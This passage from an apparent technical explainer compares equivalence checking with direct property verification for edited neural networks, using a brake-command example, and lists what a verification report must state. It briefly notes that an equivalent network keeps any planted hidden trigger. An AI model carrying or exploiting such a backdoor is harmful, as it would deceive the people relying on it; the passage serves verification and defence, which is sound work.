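A strictly equivalent network keeps all the original's faults, including any planted hidden trigger. ε-equivalence can allow a fault to grow. Suppose the brake command should be at least 0.8, but the original network gives only 0.75 on some input. With ε = 0.05, the edited network could give just over 0.70.

An equivalence check can also reject an improvement, because it treats a corrected answer as a difference. This is a good argument for proving safety properties of the edited network directly, which also leaves the verifier only one network to analyze.

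However, a list of properties is rarely complete. The collision-avoidance networks are among the most studied in the field, and their standard benchmark has ten properties, only four of which apply to all 45 networks. An edited network could satisfy all ten and still give bad advice in situations that none of them covers. Properties can also contain mistakes. Philipp's specification for a proof checker required it never to accept a false proof, but a checker that secretly rejects some valid proofs would also satisfy that specification.

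Where engineers can specify a serious hazard, verifying the direct property is better than verifying equivalence. They should test the property on the original network first, because if the original violates it, equivalence cannot help with that hazard. Equivalence can cover the network's other behavior, provided the original has a good record in testing or use. A braking system could reasonably need both a proved minimum brake command near obstacles and ε-equivalence everywhere else.

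### What a report must state

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes if anyone alters the file. A reviewer can use it to confirm which networks the engineer compared.

| Item | What to state | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Hashes of the original and edited files | The edited file's hash matches the deployed one and differs from the original's |
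| Arithmetic | Number formats, rounding, order of addition, hardware and software, or a proved rounding bound | The proof covers the calculation that will run |
| Relation | The exact formula, with ε, δ and the treatment of ties | The permitted differences are safe |
| Region | Every constraint, and the share of realistic inputs that satisfy them | The region is neither empty nor tiny |
| Tool | Version, settings, time limit, and every unverified program the result depends on | A second run gives the same result |
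| Queries resolved | Numbers proved, refuted and undecided, with all counterexamples | The three numbers add up to the total |
| Proof files | The formula, its proof, and the checker that accepted it, or a statement that no proof exists | An independent checker accepts the proof |
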